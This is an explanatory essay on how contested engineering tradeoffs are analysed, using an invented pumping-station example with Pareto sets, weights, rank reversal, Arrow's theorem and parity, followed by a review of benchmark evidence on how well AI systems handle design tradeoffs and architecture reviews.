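# Whether AI can make contested engineering tradeoff decisions, and who should be accountable for them

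## What makes an engineering tradeoff contested

An engineering tradeoff is a choice in which doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. A lighter aircraft burns less fuel but has less strength in reserve, and a program tuned for speed is often harder to maintain. Engineers make such choices every day, usually without dispute. Some become contested because the people who pay for a design, run it and live beside it rank its merits differently. AI systems now take part in this work. Whether they can make contested choices well and who should be accountable for those choices both depend on what people are disagreeing about.

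Many engineering questions have a single correct answer. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of problems for testing AI language models, includes the example of a drone that draws 200 watts for 30 minutes and therefore uses 360,000 joules. One of the hardest problems in the set is to design a delivery drone for a city, balancing range, payload and cost. Two competent engineers can agree on all the physics of that problem and still produce different designs.

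### Four pumping stations

Suppose a town must replace the pumping station that keeps its low-lying streets dry. Its engineers offer four designs, with these (invented) figures:

| Option | Cost | Yearly chance of a failure that causes a flood | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4.0 million | 1.0% | 8 months |
| B | £5.0 million | 0.4% | 12 months |
| C | £7.0 million | 0.1% | 18 months |
| D | £5.5 million | 0.5% | 14 months |

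The columns are the town's objectives. An objective is something a design should have more or less of, and the town wants less of all three. A constraint is a limit a design must meet to be acceptable, such as a building code or a deadline.

Option D can be ruled out because it costs half a million pounds more than B, fails more often and takes two months longer. An option is dominated when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates D. None of the remaining options, A, B and C, dominates another, since each step towards fewer floods requires more money and time. These undominated options form the Pareto set, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Engineers who plot it as a curve call it the Pareto front. Finding it narrows the choice, but Frommann (2026) notes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*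 that the front "does not by itself select a single design".

If the station must also be running in 10 months, when the wet season starts, only A qualifies. Councillors who might have argued for years about B and C would instead have to argue about whether the deadline is real and who set it. Constraints can even rule out every design. If the town's insurer refuses any station with a failure chance above 0.5%, no design meets both limits, and the town must relax one of them or find a fifth design.

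Options have to be checked against constraints before they are compared for dominance. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), a paper on control systems whose requirements conflict, defines an option as Pareto optimal if no other feasible option dominates it. If the site for B turned out to be unavailable, no feasible option would dominate D, and it would join A and C as a serious candidate. The paper also uses a method that finds the Pareto-optimal set without weighing the objectives. In the town's case, leaving build time aside, the method amounts to capping the chance of failure, taking the cheapest option under the cap, then moving the cap and repeating. A cap of 1.0% yields A, 0.5% yields B and 0.1% yields C, while D is never chosen. The last step is still to pick one option by a preference that suits the situation.

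### What a weight is

That preference usually takes the form of weights. A weight is how much of one objective a decision-maker would give up for a unit of another. Leave build time aside again. Moving from A to B costs £1.0 million and takes 0.6 percentage points off the yearly chance of a flood, or about £167,000 for each tenth of a point. Moving from B to C costs £2.0 million for another 0.3 points, or about £667,000 per tenth. A town that would pay less than £167,000 for a tenth of a point should build A. One that would pay more than £667,000 should build C, and anything in between points to B. (What a tenth of a point is worth depends, of course, on how much damage a flood would do.)

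The effect of a weight depends heavily on how the analyst scales the criteria, as Frommann points out. Suppose the council gives cost and flood risk 50% each and converts both to a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the risk scale runs from 0.1% to 1.0%, the range of the designs on offer, B gets the best total. If a consultant runs it from zero to 10% instead, because some old stations are that bad, A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about floods. This is a good reason to state weights as exchange rates, in pounds per tenth of a percentage point of risk, and to distrust bare percentages.

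Adding up weighted scores can also exclude an option that no other option dominates. Suppose B cost £6.5 million. It would still be cheaper than C and safer than A, so neither would dominate it. Yet B would not win under any weight on flood risk, because a weight high enough to justify paying for B over A would also justify paying for C over B. Frommann tested this on a smooth curve of the same shape, trying 99 weights between 0.01 and 0.99. The weighted sum picked only the two ends of the curve, while three other ways of combining the objectives reached compromises in the middle. Somebody therefore has to choose the formula as well as the weights, and that choice is also part of the preference.

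### Four things people disagree about

A contested decision is a choice within the Pareto set on which informed people disagree because they have different goals, weigh goals differently, or tolerate different levels of risk. People also disagree about facts, and in public meetings they tend to mix all four kinds of disagreement.

Some disputes are about facts. A resident may doubt that A's failure rate is only 1.0%. She and the engineers can check the records of similar stations, and with enough records they ought to arrive at the same number. They may need a lot of them. A hundred station-years without a failure would happen 37% of the time if the true rate were 1.0%, and 67% of the time if it were 0.4%, so such a record would barely help distinguish A's rate from B's. Measurement could still settle the dispute in principle, even where collecting enough records is impractical.

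People who disagree about goals may disagree about which objectives belong in the table. Suppose B would stand in a wetland and D on an old car park. For a resident who cares about the wetland, B no longer beats D on every objective, so D can no longer be ruled out. Whether one option dominates another therefore depends on which objectives are listed. People may also want opposite things from the same quantity. Farmers may want the station to hold the water table low, while a wildlife trust wants it high. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that several actors may hold conflicting preferences about the same performance. It works through six small constructed problems, with at most two actors in each, and finds that ranking options by their performance does not guarantee a choice that fits the actors' preferences. Real projects are more complicated, so there is little reason to expect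 ranking to guarantee such a choice there.

People who accept both the figures and the list can still disagree about the weights. A pensioner whose house stands on a hill might think a tenth of a point is worth £100,000 of the town's money, and a shopkeeper on the lowest street might say £800,000. He therefore wants A and she wants C, and studying the pumps further won't settle their disagreement. *Relative rationality* (2019) describes the same position in aircraft design, where an all-steel aircraft would need too much fuel and a very light one might break up in the air. It concludes that the designer's place on the frontier between them is "completely subjective". That is right in that the correct weight can't be measured, but too strong if it means that people can't reason about weights. The shopkeeper can argue, for instance, that the town allowed building on the low street and so owes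 the people there some protection, and the pensioner can judge whether that is a good reason.

Tolerance of risk is the hardest of the four to spot, because it can look like a disagreement about weights. Two councillors may agree on how bad a flood would be and still prefer different options. Over thirty years, A has about a 26% chance of at least one flood-causing failure and C about 3%. One councillor compares the average losses and would pay no more than the difference between them. The other would pay well above that to be nearly sure of avoiding a flood, as people do when they insure their homes. Risk tolerance also depends on circumstances. A national agency with 500 stations like A can expect around five failures a year and budget for them, but the town has only one station, and a single failure might ruin it financially.

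Better measurement can resolve only the disagreement about facts. A practical test is to ask an objector whether she would still object if the disputed figure turned out as the engineers claim. If she would, another survey would waste money. Delft Design for Values (2018), a research institute, reports that the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed something similar. His "value hierarchy" links a broad value such as safety to norms and then to specific design requirements. He suggested drawing one for each stakeholder to find out whether they disagree about what a value means, about a norm or requirement, or about the tradeoff between values.

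### Wrong answers remain wrong

Some answers can be wrong even when no single answer is correct. If only cost, flooding and build time matter, a council that picks D wastes half a million pounds and gets a worse station. A council that picks B when the station must be running within 10 months breaks a constraint, even if reasonable people like B. A council that says a tenth of a point is worth £200,000 and then builds C to reduce flood risk acts inconsistently with its own priorities. If a council chooses a dominated option, it is worth asking why before calling the choice an error, because the council may have had a reason outside these criteria, such as the wetland.

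In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) based a test for language models on this distinction. Its 101 design tasks have no unique "golden design". One task is to design a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank, which infinitely many controllers could do. A design passes if a simulation shows that it meets the stated requirements. None of the twelve models tested, all since superseded, passed more than 35% of the time. A pass shows that a design is acceptable, but not that it strikes the balance its owner would want.

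### The same structure in software

Software decisions involve the same kind of tradeoff, which matters because software is where researchers have run most of the direct experiments on AI and tradeoffs. A distributed database keeps copies of its data on several machines. Its owner wants consistency, meaning that every copy gives the same up-to-date answer, and availability, meaning that every request gets a response. When the network between the machines breaks, the owner cannot have both. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that a server cut off from the others cannot tell whether one of them has accepted a new value, so it must either reply and risk being wrong or not respond.

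The computer scientist Eric Brewer first proposed this tradeoff in 1998 and gave a keynote talk on it in 2000. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) expressed it as a numerical relation. During a network break, keeping inconsistency below a chosen limit makes waiting times grow without bound, while limiting waiting times makes inconsistency grow instead.

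What to do about it depends on what the data are for. Gilbert and Lynch observe that an online shop can let a shopping cart occasionally lose a recent update, but its billing records have to be right. Even banks often do not insist on consistency. Brewer (2012), in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, explains that a cash machine cut off from its bank keeps paying out because availability brings in revenue, but only up to a limit, such as $200, to keep the possible loss small. A design that gives up consistency or availability while the network is healthy is close to option D, because it usually gets little in return.

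### Five tasks in one decision

"Making the decision" covers several jobs, and a person or a machine can be good at one and bad at the next:

1. Generating options. Somebody has to think of A, B, C and D.
2. Predicting their consequences. This is where the costs, failure rates and build times come from.
3. Setting priorities, which means fixing the objectives, the constraints, the weights and the tolerance of risk.
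4. Choosing one option in the light of those predictions and priorities.
5. Answering for the choice, that is, explaining and justifying it to people who can judge it and impose consequences.

People tend to underrate the work of coming up with options. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, Dutch planners intended to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a dam. Environmentalists and fishermen objected and asked for higher dikes instead. The argument lasted until 1972, when a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in ordinary weather and shut when a storm threatened. The Dutch eventually built such a barrier, an option that comparing the dam with the dikes would not have produced.

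Setting priorities and choosing are hard to separate in practice. Choosing is arithmetic only when the weights and predictions are fully stated; otherwise, whoever chooses also sets the priorities, knowingly or not. For example, a council that votes for B on grounds of cost and flood risk has acted as if a tenth of a point were worth between £167,000 and £667,000, even if no councillor named a figure.

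The same goes for a machine. A chatbot that recommends B gives advice, and a person still signs the contract. An AI agent can also take actions with tools, such as editing code or running commands. If it is asked to set up a database for a shop, it may choose between consistency and availability before the shop's owner has said which matters more or learned that there was a choice.

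## How goals and context change the right answer

The table of pumping stations does not show which of A, B and C the town should build, but one more number may be enough to settle it. Call that number L, the damage a single flood does, in millions of pounds. Over 30 years the town can expect 0.30 floods with A (30 years at 1.0% a year), 0.12 with B and 0.03 with C. If the town wants the lowest average cost, and counts a pound of damage in year 30 the same as a pound today, each station's total is its price plus its expected flood damage:

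- A: 4 + 0.30L
- B: 5 + 0.12L
- C: 7 + 0.03L

B costs £1 million more than A and avoids 0.18 floods, so it is worth the extra money if a flood does more than £5.6 million of damage (1 ÷ 0.18). C costs £2 million more than B and avoids a further 0.09 floods, so it is worth the extra if a flood does more than £22.2 million of damage. D is never the best choice because B dominates it.

### What a flood costs

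L depends on what stands on the low ground. With three invented values, the totals in millions of pounds come out like this:

| What floods | L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 3 | **4.9** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Shops and houses | 12 | 7.6 | **6.4** | 7.4 |
| A hospital | 40 | 16.0 | 9.8 | **8.2** |

The pumps are identical in every row, and an engineer who knew everything about them would still need to know about the street.

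The right choice also depends on the discount rate and the planning period. If the town discounts future damage at 3.5% a year, the thresholds rise to about £9.1 million and £36 million. For a town facing £8 million of damage per flood, this changes the right choice from B to A. If the town plans for 60 years instead of 30 and doesn't discount, the original thresholds halve.

Software owners can do the same sum for outages. If a second data centre costs £200,000 and prevents five hours of downtime each year, it pays for itself when an hour of downtime costs more than £40,000. It may well be worth the money for a payments company, but not for a local history society.

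The warehouse figure is fairly easy to defend. Ruined stock has an invoice price, and insurers know what it costs to dry out a building. Besides repairs, the hospital's losses include cancelled operations, patients moved in the night and perhaps deaths, none of which has a market price. Economists usually estimate a value by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

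People dispute that method on several grounds. Rich people can pay more, so using the raw figures would protect rich streets first unless the analyst applies one average to everybody. People also object more to risks imposed on them than to risks they chose. A price drawn from tiny risks spread over a city may not suit a ward where a few identifiable patients face a large risk. Disruption is similarly hard to value, because an hour's delay harms a commuter much less than it harms somebody on the way to dialysis.

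Some people refuse to trade off certain values at all. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, point out that psychologists call these "protected" or "sacred" values, and that engineers increasingly have to consider value-laden criteria such as safety and sustainability from the first sketches.

A council that refuses to put a price on a life still implies one by what it chooses to build. Suppose a flood at the hospital would do £10 million of ordinary damage and kill two people on average. A council that builds B has declined to pay £22.2 million for each flood that C would avoid, so it has acted as if preventing each death were worth less than £6.1 million. Building C would also imply a limit, because a £20 million station would presumably be safer still and the council isn't building that either. The objectors are right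 that £6.1 million doesn't measure what a life is worth, but it is still useful for the council to know what its choice implies.

According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, British officials may use weighted scoring on public spending decisions only to cut down a long list. For the shortlist they should use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the effects, or cost-effectiveness analysis, which gives the cost per unit of effect. In the town's case, cost-effectiveness analysis would show that B avoids floods at £5.6 million each and C avoids further ones at £22.2 million each, but somebody must still decide whether avoiding a flood is worth that much. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public projects, describes the purpose of appraisal as helping decision makers understand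 impacts and tradeoffs, and treats appraisal as only one stage of the process.

### How a scoring table can reverse itself

Many design teams compare designs using points instead of money. They score each design on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the results. Jacobs and colleagues give an example with three concepts for a production process, here called X, Y and Z, and four equally weighted criteria. The team first grades each concept on each criterion from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). Then it scores them again, giving 3 points to the best concept on each criterion, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst.

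| Criterion | X (grade / rank points) | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Safety | 5 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Controllability | 4 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| Revenues | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| **Total** | **14** / 8 | 13 / **9** | 11 / 7 |

X has the higher total with grades and Y has the higher total with rank points, though nobody's opinion of any concept has changed. On safety, X leads Y by four points with grades but by only two with rank points. Jacobs and colleagues add that neither total means much if the points only record an order, because adding them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5.

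The second method also selects a concept whose safety is "inadequate". As a partial remedy, the Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and removing the options that fail it before scoring. A minimum of 2 for safety would rule out Y before the scores were added up.

Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change the winner. In the council's even split between cost and flood risk, each scale runs from 0 for the best option on the list to 1 for the worst, and the lowest total wins. Somebody then proposes E, which would patch up the old station for £4.2 million and leave a 5% yearly chance of a flood. A is cheaper than E and has a fifth of the flood risk.

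| Option | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | **0.09** |
| B | **0.33** | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | – | 0.53 |

Adding E, which ranks last, means A wins the contract, because E widens the risk scale from 0.9 percentage points to 4.9, much as the scale of zero to 10% did before. Analysts call this rank reversal. A consultant who favoured A could cause it deliberately by adding an option like E, which would make the list look more thorough.

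Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, trace the argument about rank reversal to 1980s papers on the analytic hierarchy process, a popular scoring method that Thomas Saaty published in 1980. That method originally divided each option's score by the total for all the options, so adding even an exact copy of a leading design could reduce the leader's advantage on the criteria where it did well. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear proposed dividing by the highest score instead. Saaty and Luis Vargas defended some reversals as legitimate, and in some cases they have a point, because a new option can carry information about the old ones. Option E carries no such information, because a proposal to patch the old station doesn't change how much damage a flood would do.

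Tying weights to real differences between the options fixes this. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the gap between the best and worst option on each criterion matters, rather than how important "safety" or "cost" is in general. If adding E widens the gap, they have to judge it again. An exchange rate between money and risk avoids this step. At £300,000 for each tenth of a percentage point of risk, B beats A and C with or without E.

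### Three parties and no majority

So far, one decision-maker has had one set of weights. Now suppose three parties have an equal say. The treasurer wants the cheapest station and ranks the options A, B, C. The residents rank them C, A, B because C floods least and building B would close their street for a year. The company that will operate the station ranks them B, C, A because it already runs pumps like B's and A would mean the most call-outs at night.

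The treasurer and the residents prefer A to B, the treasurer and the operator prefer B to C, and the residents and the operator prefer C to A. Each party's ranking is consistent, yet every option loses a majority vote to another. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this can happen.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the council puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the final winner is B.

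Points don't settle the matter either. In a Borda count, each party gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its third, and here every station gets 6. If D is put back on the list, a first choice gets 4 points, a second 3, and so on. D is worse than B in every respect, so each party ranks it directly below B. The totals become 8 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C and 6 for D. B now wins because D was added, even though nobody would build D.

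In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that such trouble is not peculiar to these two voting methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might want of any procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It always produces a consistent order, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
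- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a "dictator", whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates the second because it can produce a cycle, as the stations example shows. The Borda count violates the last because the ranking of two options can depend on how people rank a third. Letting the treasurer decide violates only the fourth, because one person determines the result.

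The theorem still allows some groups to rank their options consistently. If each of three parties were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a majority cycle would occur in 12 cases out of 216, or about 6%. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, but real preferences aren't random, and the likelihood of a cycle depends heavily on how similarly people frame the choice.

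### Does Arrow's theorem limit engineering design?

Engineers have argued about this since the 1990s, and the answer matters for any software presented as able to compute the best design for a group.

In 1996 the American engineer George Hazelrigg argued that popular methods telling engineers to maximise customer satisfaction are logically inconsistent. A design should satisfy customers, he reasoned, but customers are many people with different preferences, and a group's preferences can cycle. He concluded that "customer satisfaction, taken in the aggregate for the group of customers, does not exist". He also argued that acting on inconsistent preferences loses money. Somebody who prefers a pear to an apple, an orange to a pear and an apple to an orange would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the same apple and three pennies fewer. He proposed that each project state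 one utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, and that every engineer work to it.

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies to engineering only indirectly. They argued that a design may involve many people, but the decision combines criteria such as weight and cost, and engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference across those criteria. Arrow's voters can't do this because they submit only a ranking. No sensible engineer would choose between the pumping stations by giving cost, build time and flood risk one vote each, because A would then beat both B and C by two votes to one, however catastrophic a flood might be.

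Scott and Antonsson's second argument rests on a claim, quoted in Gaertner (2018), *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, that nearly all engineering requirements take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. If every criterion has a best point along a common line and ranks options lower the further they lie from it, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Gaertner answers with four designs, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power. Weight ranks them *a, b, c, d*, power-to-weight ratio ranks them *c, b, d, a*, and cost ranks them *d, a, b, c*. Each criterion is a simple case of more or less being better, yet two of the three rank *a* above *b*, two rank *b* above *d*, and two rank *d* above *a*. The argument therefore fails in general, though it may hold in many particular cases.

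Maarten Franssen, a Dutch philosopher of technology, defended the theorem's relevance in 2005. He argued that criteria and voters pose a problem with the same structure, because in both cases several rankings have to be merged into one. He also held that a preference is mental and isn't determined by a design's physical properties. A designer may rank the options by weight in any order, so a general method has to handle every order. He acknowledged that criteria rarely count equally, whereas voters normally do. Gaertner thinks this difference is easy to accommodate, for instance by counting an important criterion more than once.

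Jacobs and colleagues show that the two sides disagree partly because they were answering different questions. Hazelrigg was combining people's preferences, while Scott and Antonsson were combining the performance of designs. They also assumed different information. Workable procedures exist when someone can compare how strongly different people or criteria favour an option. Knowing each of those strengths separately isn't enough to escape the impossibility.

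Jacobs and colleagues think it would be "very exceptional" for all the measures in a real design to be comparable. For instance, strength can be traded against cost only within limits, because a product that is too weak breaks and is worth nothing. That seems too pessimistic for a problem like the town's, where constraints can remove the designs that break and a stated value of L can put the rest on a single scale. Their scepticism is more convincing when the parties disagree about L. A program can average their figures, but doing so is a decision to count each party's pound, and each party's fear of flooding, equally. Arrow's theorem does not address who is entitled to make that decision.

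### When the best option may not exist

The argument over Arrow rests on the assumption that a good method would produce a ranking. According to three older lines of thought, a hard choice may not call for one. Each implies a different course of action for an optimiser, meaning any person or program that searches for the highest-scoring option.

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, doubted that people can find the best option, because they don't know all the alternatives, can't work out every consequence, and have limited time. In the 1950s he proposed that they satisfice, which means setting an acceptable level for each goal and taking the first option that meets them all. They raise their standards if good options are easy to find and lower them if none turn up.

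The town might look for a station that costs no more than £6 million, has at most a 0.5% yearly chance of a flood and takes no longer than 15 months. Both B and D qualify. If the engineers draw up D first, they stop there and never find B. This is a drawback of satisficing, but stopping is reasonable if finding B would have cost more than B saves. An optimiser based on Simon's approach needs acceptable levels and a rule for when to stop, and its result depends on the order in which it searches. Cheap computing weakens the case for stopping early where a simulation can test a design, but it doesn't help anybody decide whether 0.5% is safe enough.

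The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber made a more radical objection in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of stating it already implies a kind of solution. The planner has no test for when it is solved and no complete list of possible solutions. Those solutions are better or worse, not true or false. Every attempt also counts, because a planner can't build a motorway as a trial and then restore the neighbourhood.

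The right options depend on why the town floods. If the cause is weak pumps, the options are A to D. If the cause is that developers paved the fields upstream, the town should be looking at ponds and planning rules. If the town should never have allowed building on the low street, it could buy the houses and move people out. The table lists only A to D, so whoever drew it up has already settled the main dispute, which is about the cause. An optimiser can find the best option in the table without addressing that dispute. On this view, an optimiser is useful for tame pieces of the problem, and people should expect to redraw the table after arguing about its results.

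Taken strictly, though, Rittel and Webber's description would make almost any public project wicked, even the pump purchases that towns regularly complete. The description works better if wickedness is a matter of degree. If everyone agrees that the old station must be replaced, the decision is much less wicked, even if flooding in general remains a wicked problem.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that the options may be clear but questions how they compare. She argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Suppose a councillor has studied B and C at length, finds neither better, and is still torn after B's price drops by £10,000. If B and C had been equally good, as people usually assume when neither option is better, the price cut would have made B better. Some philosophers conclude instead that the two are incomparable.

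This differs from incommensurability, which means only that two values share no unit of measurement. Money and safety may share no natural unit, but a station that costs £1 less and floods every week is plainly worse than C. Chang uses cases like this to argue against incomparability. If that terrible station were improved in small steps until it was as good as B, she argues, it would be odd for one small step to suddenly make it impossible to compare with C.

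A single score can't represent parity, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another, and even a £1 price cut would break a tie. A range of weights represents it better. Suppose the councillor finds any rate between £500,000 and £900,000 per tenth of a point reasonable. C beats B above £667,000, which is inside her range, so the range doesn't settle the choice. If B were £10,000 cheaper, the crossing point would move to £670,000 and the choice would still be unsettled. An optimiser working with ranges would return both stations and show how they differ. Chang says that a person facing options on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason she didn't have before. The council might commit to making theirs a town that protects its lowest street, and build C.

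Other philosophers suggest that one station may be better but the councillor can't tell which, or that "better" may be vague here, as "bald" is. If the problem is ignorance, more study could help. The range of weights looks the same under all these explanations, so an optimiser can't determine which is correct.

### Reaching a choice anyway

Engineering firms have used imperfect methods for decades, and Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) defend one of them on these grounds in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*. Many designers compare options two at a time in a chart and count the wins, which produces the same ranking as the Borda count. Dym and colleagues accept that losing the independence of irrelevant alternatives is devastating in theory, but find it unclear that the loss does much damage in practice. Gaertner quotes their claim that such rankings "often produce good designs". This defence is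 weaker for contested decisions, because people disagree about which designs are good. It is stronger when a design can be tested later, for example by whether the product worked and sold.

Some methods avoid this problem by not adding up scores. The British engineer Stuart Pugh had teams compare each concept with a reference design and mark it better, worse or the same on each criterion. Jacobs and colleagues note that Pugh insisted nobody should sum the marks, which were meant to guide the discussion. Hazelrigg objected that a team still votes when it agrees on each mark, but Pugh's defenders denied that this was voting. Either way, a team can use the marks to find where a concept is weak, then improve it or combine it with another. Some software teams hold structured architecture reviews for a similar purpose.

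Negotiation can also remove a cycle. The residents put B last only because building it would close their street. If the contractor can bring its lorries in from the other side for a modest sum, the residents may rank the stations C, B, A. B then beats A with the votes of the residents and the operator, and beats C with the votes of the treasurer and the operator. The three parties' preferences now fit on a single line from cheap to safe, and when that happens the middle voter's favourite wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences into this kind of order, even when they still disagree about what is best.

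People may not even need to agree on the weights. If the treasurer thinks a flood would cost £7 million and the residents think £20 million, both should want B, because it is the best choice for any figure between £5.6 million and £22.2 million. Where the estimates spread more widely, the council can compare how much more each option might cost than the best choice. If L could be anything from £3 million to £40 million, A could cost up to £7.8 million more, C up to £2.2 million more and B up to £1.6 million more. That is a good argument for B that the council can put to people who disagree about L, but it depends on the range. If £60 million is also credible, C has the smallest worst-case extra cost, so somebody has to decide whether that figure is credible.

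## How well AI weighs tradeoffs when the goals are given

Suppose the council agrees that cutting the yearly chance of a flood by a tenth of a percentage point is worth £300,000, and asks an AI system which station to build. The answer is B, and a councillor can check it with simple arithmetic. Few real briefs are so complete. A council is more likely to ask for a station that is "safe, affordable and ready reasonably soon". That brief gives the goals but not their weights, so A, B and C could each be a sensible reply. Testing how well AI handles such a brief therefore requires a way to mark answers when no single one is correct.

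### Marking an answer without an answer key

Researchers have mostly used five tests. Each catches some bad answers and lets others through, as the town's stations show:

| Test | A bad answer it catches | A bad answer it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the design meet every constraint? | B, when the station must be running in 10 months | A, next to a hospital, when the brief sets no limit on flood risk |
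| Does another option dominate it? | D | C, for a street of warehouses |
| Does it fit the stated priorities? | C, at £300,000 per tenth of a point | Almost any, if the priorities are vague |
| Does the answer survive rewording? | B for "a 0.4% chance of a flood" but C for "a 99.6% chance of staying dry" | The cheapest station, recommended to every town |
| Do experts rate it highly? | An analysis that forgets the pumps need electricity | A long, fluent report with a wrong failure rate in it |

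The measure closest to what the council cares about is how well a choice fits the stated priorities. But once those priorities are precise enough to test against, choosing is only arithmetic. Most of the evidence is about earlier work, such as thinking of options, predicting their effects and making a vague brief precise.

### Scores on design problems

Tests of engineering ability usually check constraints or rely on expert marking. Zhou and colleagues drew EngiBench's 43 open-ended problems and their official marking schemes from modelling competitions. Language models marked the answers, and people reviewed the marks. The human answers averaged 8.74, while the best of 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored close to 7. The human answers came from prize-winning entries and top students, so they set a higher standard than ordinary practice would.

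The models did moderately well at balancing objectives and worse at applying specialist knowledge and handling uncertainty. On one problem, Llama 4 scored 0 for balancing objectives because it did not analyze the tradeoffs, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5 for a structured analysis. Under a marking scheme like this, a model can earn marks just for discussing a tradeoff.

In simulator tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had the best pass rate, at 34%. On a subset of 71 tasks, it passed almost 60% after ten rounds of seeing the simulator's results and trying again. This is closer to how engineers work, and it suggests that the 34% figure understates what o3 could do with access to a simulator. When the researchers sorted three models' errors by type, missing specialist knowledge and broken constraints made up 55% to 67%, and faulty arithmetic no more than 9%. These models often failed to produce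 an acceptable design, so they didn't reach the stage where the weights given to different goals matter.

Models from 2026 still have this trouble on demanding tasks. In *SimuVerity* (2026), six AI agents had to build working models of engineered systems in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their controls. The agents delivered a file in 84% of runs and a file that ran in 69%, but only 48% of runs met the benchmark's standard for a qualified engineering implementation. Their designs scored lowest on handling varied operating conditions and recovering from disturbances. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 optimisation tasks, comes closest to testing tradeoffs directly. It reports that agents improve simple controllers effectively but often struggle to balance several objectives in complex physical systems.

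The AI data company Mercor tested models on longer projects, such as designing an aircraft, in *OWE-Bench* (2026). The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%. Models also overestimated how well their work would do on hidden test cases by an average of 21 points. Such errors can lead to a bad tradeoff even when the goals are weighted correctly. For example, a designer who is too optimistic about an untried pump but realistic about one with a long record will choose the untried pump too often.

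### How software architects review a tradeoff

Expert ratings are more informative when the experts follow a set procedure. Software architects have had one since the late 1990s, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed. An evaluation team meets the architects and the stakeholders, meaning the people who will pay for, run or use the system. Carnegie Mellon University (2002) lists nine steps, which an invented online shop can illustrate:

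1. The evaluation team explains the method.
2. Somebody presents the business drivers, which are the goals and limits that the system exists to serve. The shop must get through its January sale and must never lose a paid order.
3. The architect presents the architecture.
4. The team identifies the main design approaches. The shop keeps copies of its data in two cities.
5. The group draws a utility tree. Its branches are qualities such as speed and reliability, and its leaves are scenarios specific enough to test. Each scenario gets one rating for its importance to the business and another for how hard it will be to achieve.
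6. The team works out how the design approaches handle the scenarios with the highest ratings.
7. Stakeholders suggest further scenarios and rank them.
8. The team repeats its analysis with the new scenarios.
9. The team presents its findings.

Two of the shop's scenarios might be that 99% of customers see a confirmation within two seconds during the sale, and that no confirmed order disappears if a data centre loses power. The architect has decided to confirm an order only after both cities have stored it. The wait affects whether the shop meets the two-second target, so the decision is a sensitivity point for speed. It is also a sensitivity point for reliability, and because it helps reliability but harms speed, it is a tradeoff point. If nobody has measured how long the second city takes to reply on the busiest day, the team records the decision as a risk, meaning it could cause harm if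 left alone. The team records decisions that look sound as non-risks.

*Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, by Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, describes ATAM's aim as finding where design decisions affect a quality, so that architects can think hard about those decisions and focus their analysis and prototypes on them. The method doesn't choose between the two-second target and the safety of the orders. Stakeholders set the priorities, and Carnegie Mellon's rules tell the team to write down exactly what they say. An AI system that runs the method alone has to get those priorities from somewhere else.

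### AI systems that imitate the review

*Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot on coursework from student teams who had carried out an ATAM review. The study started with nine teams and dropped two whose scenarios were poor. Copilot listed more tradeoffs than the students in all seven remaining cases. One team had named a single tradeoff, between security and performance, where Copilot named six. Copilot's choice of scenarios differed sharply from the students' in only 4 of 30 comparisons.

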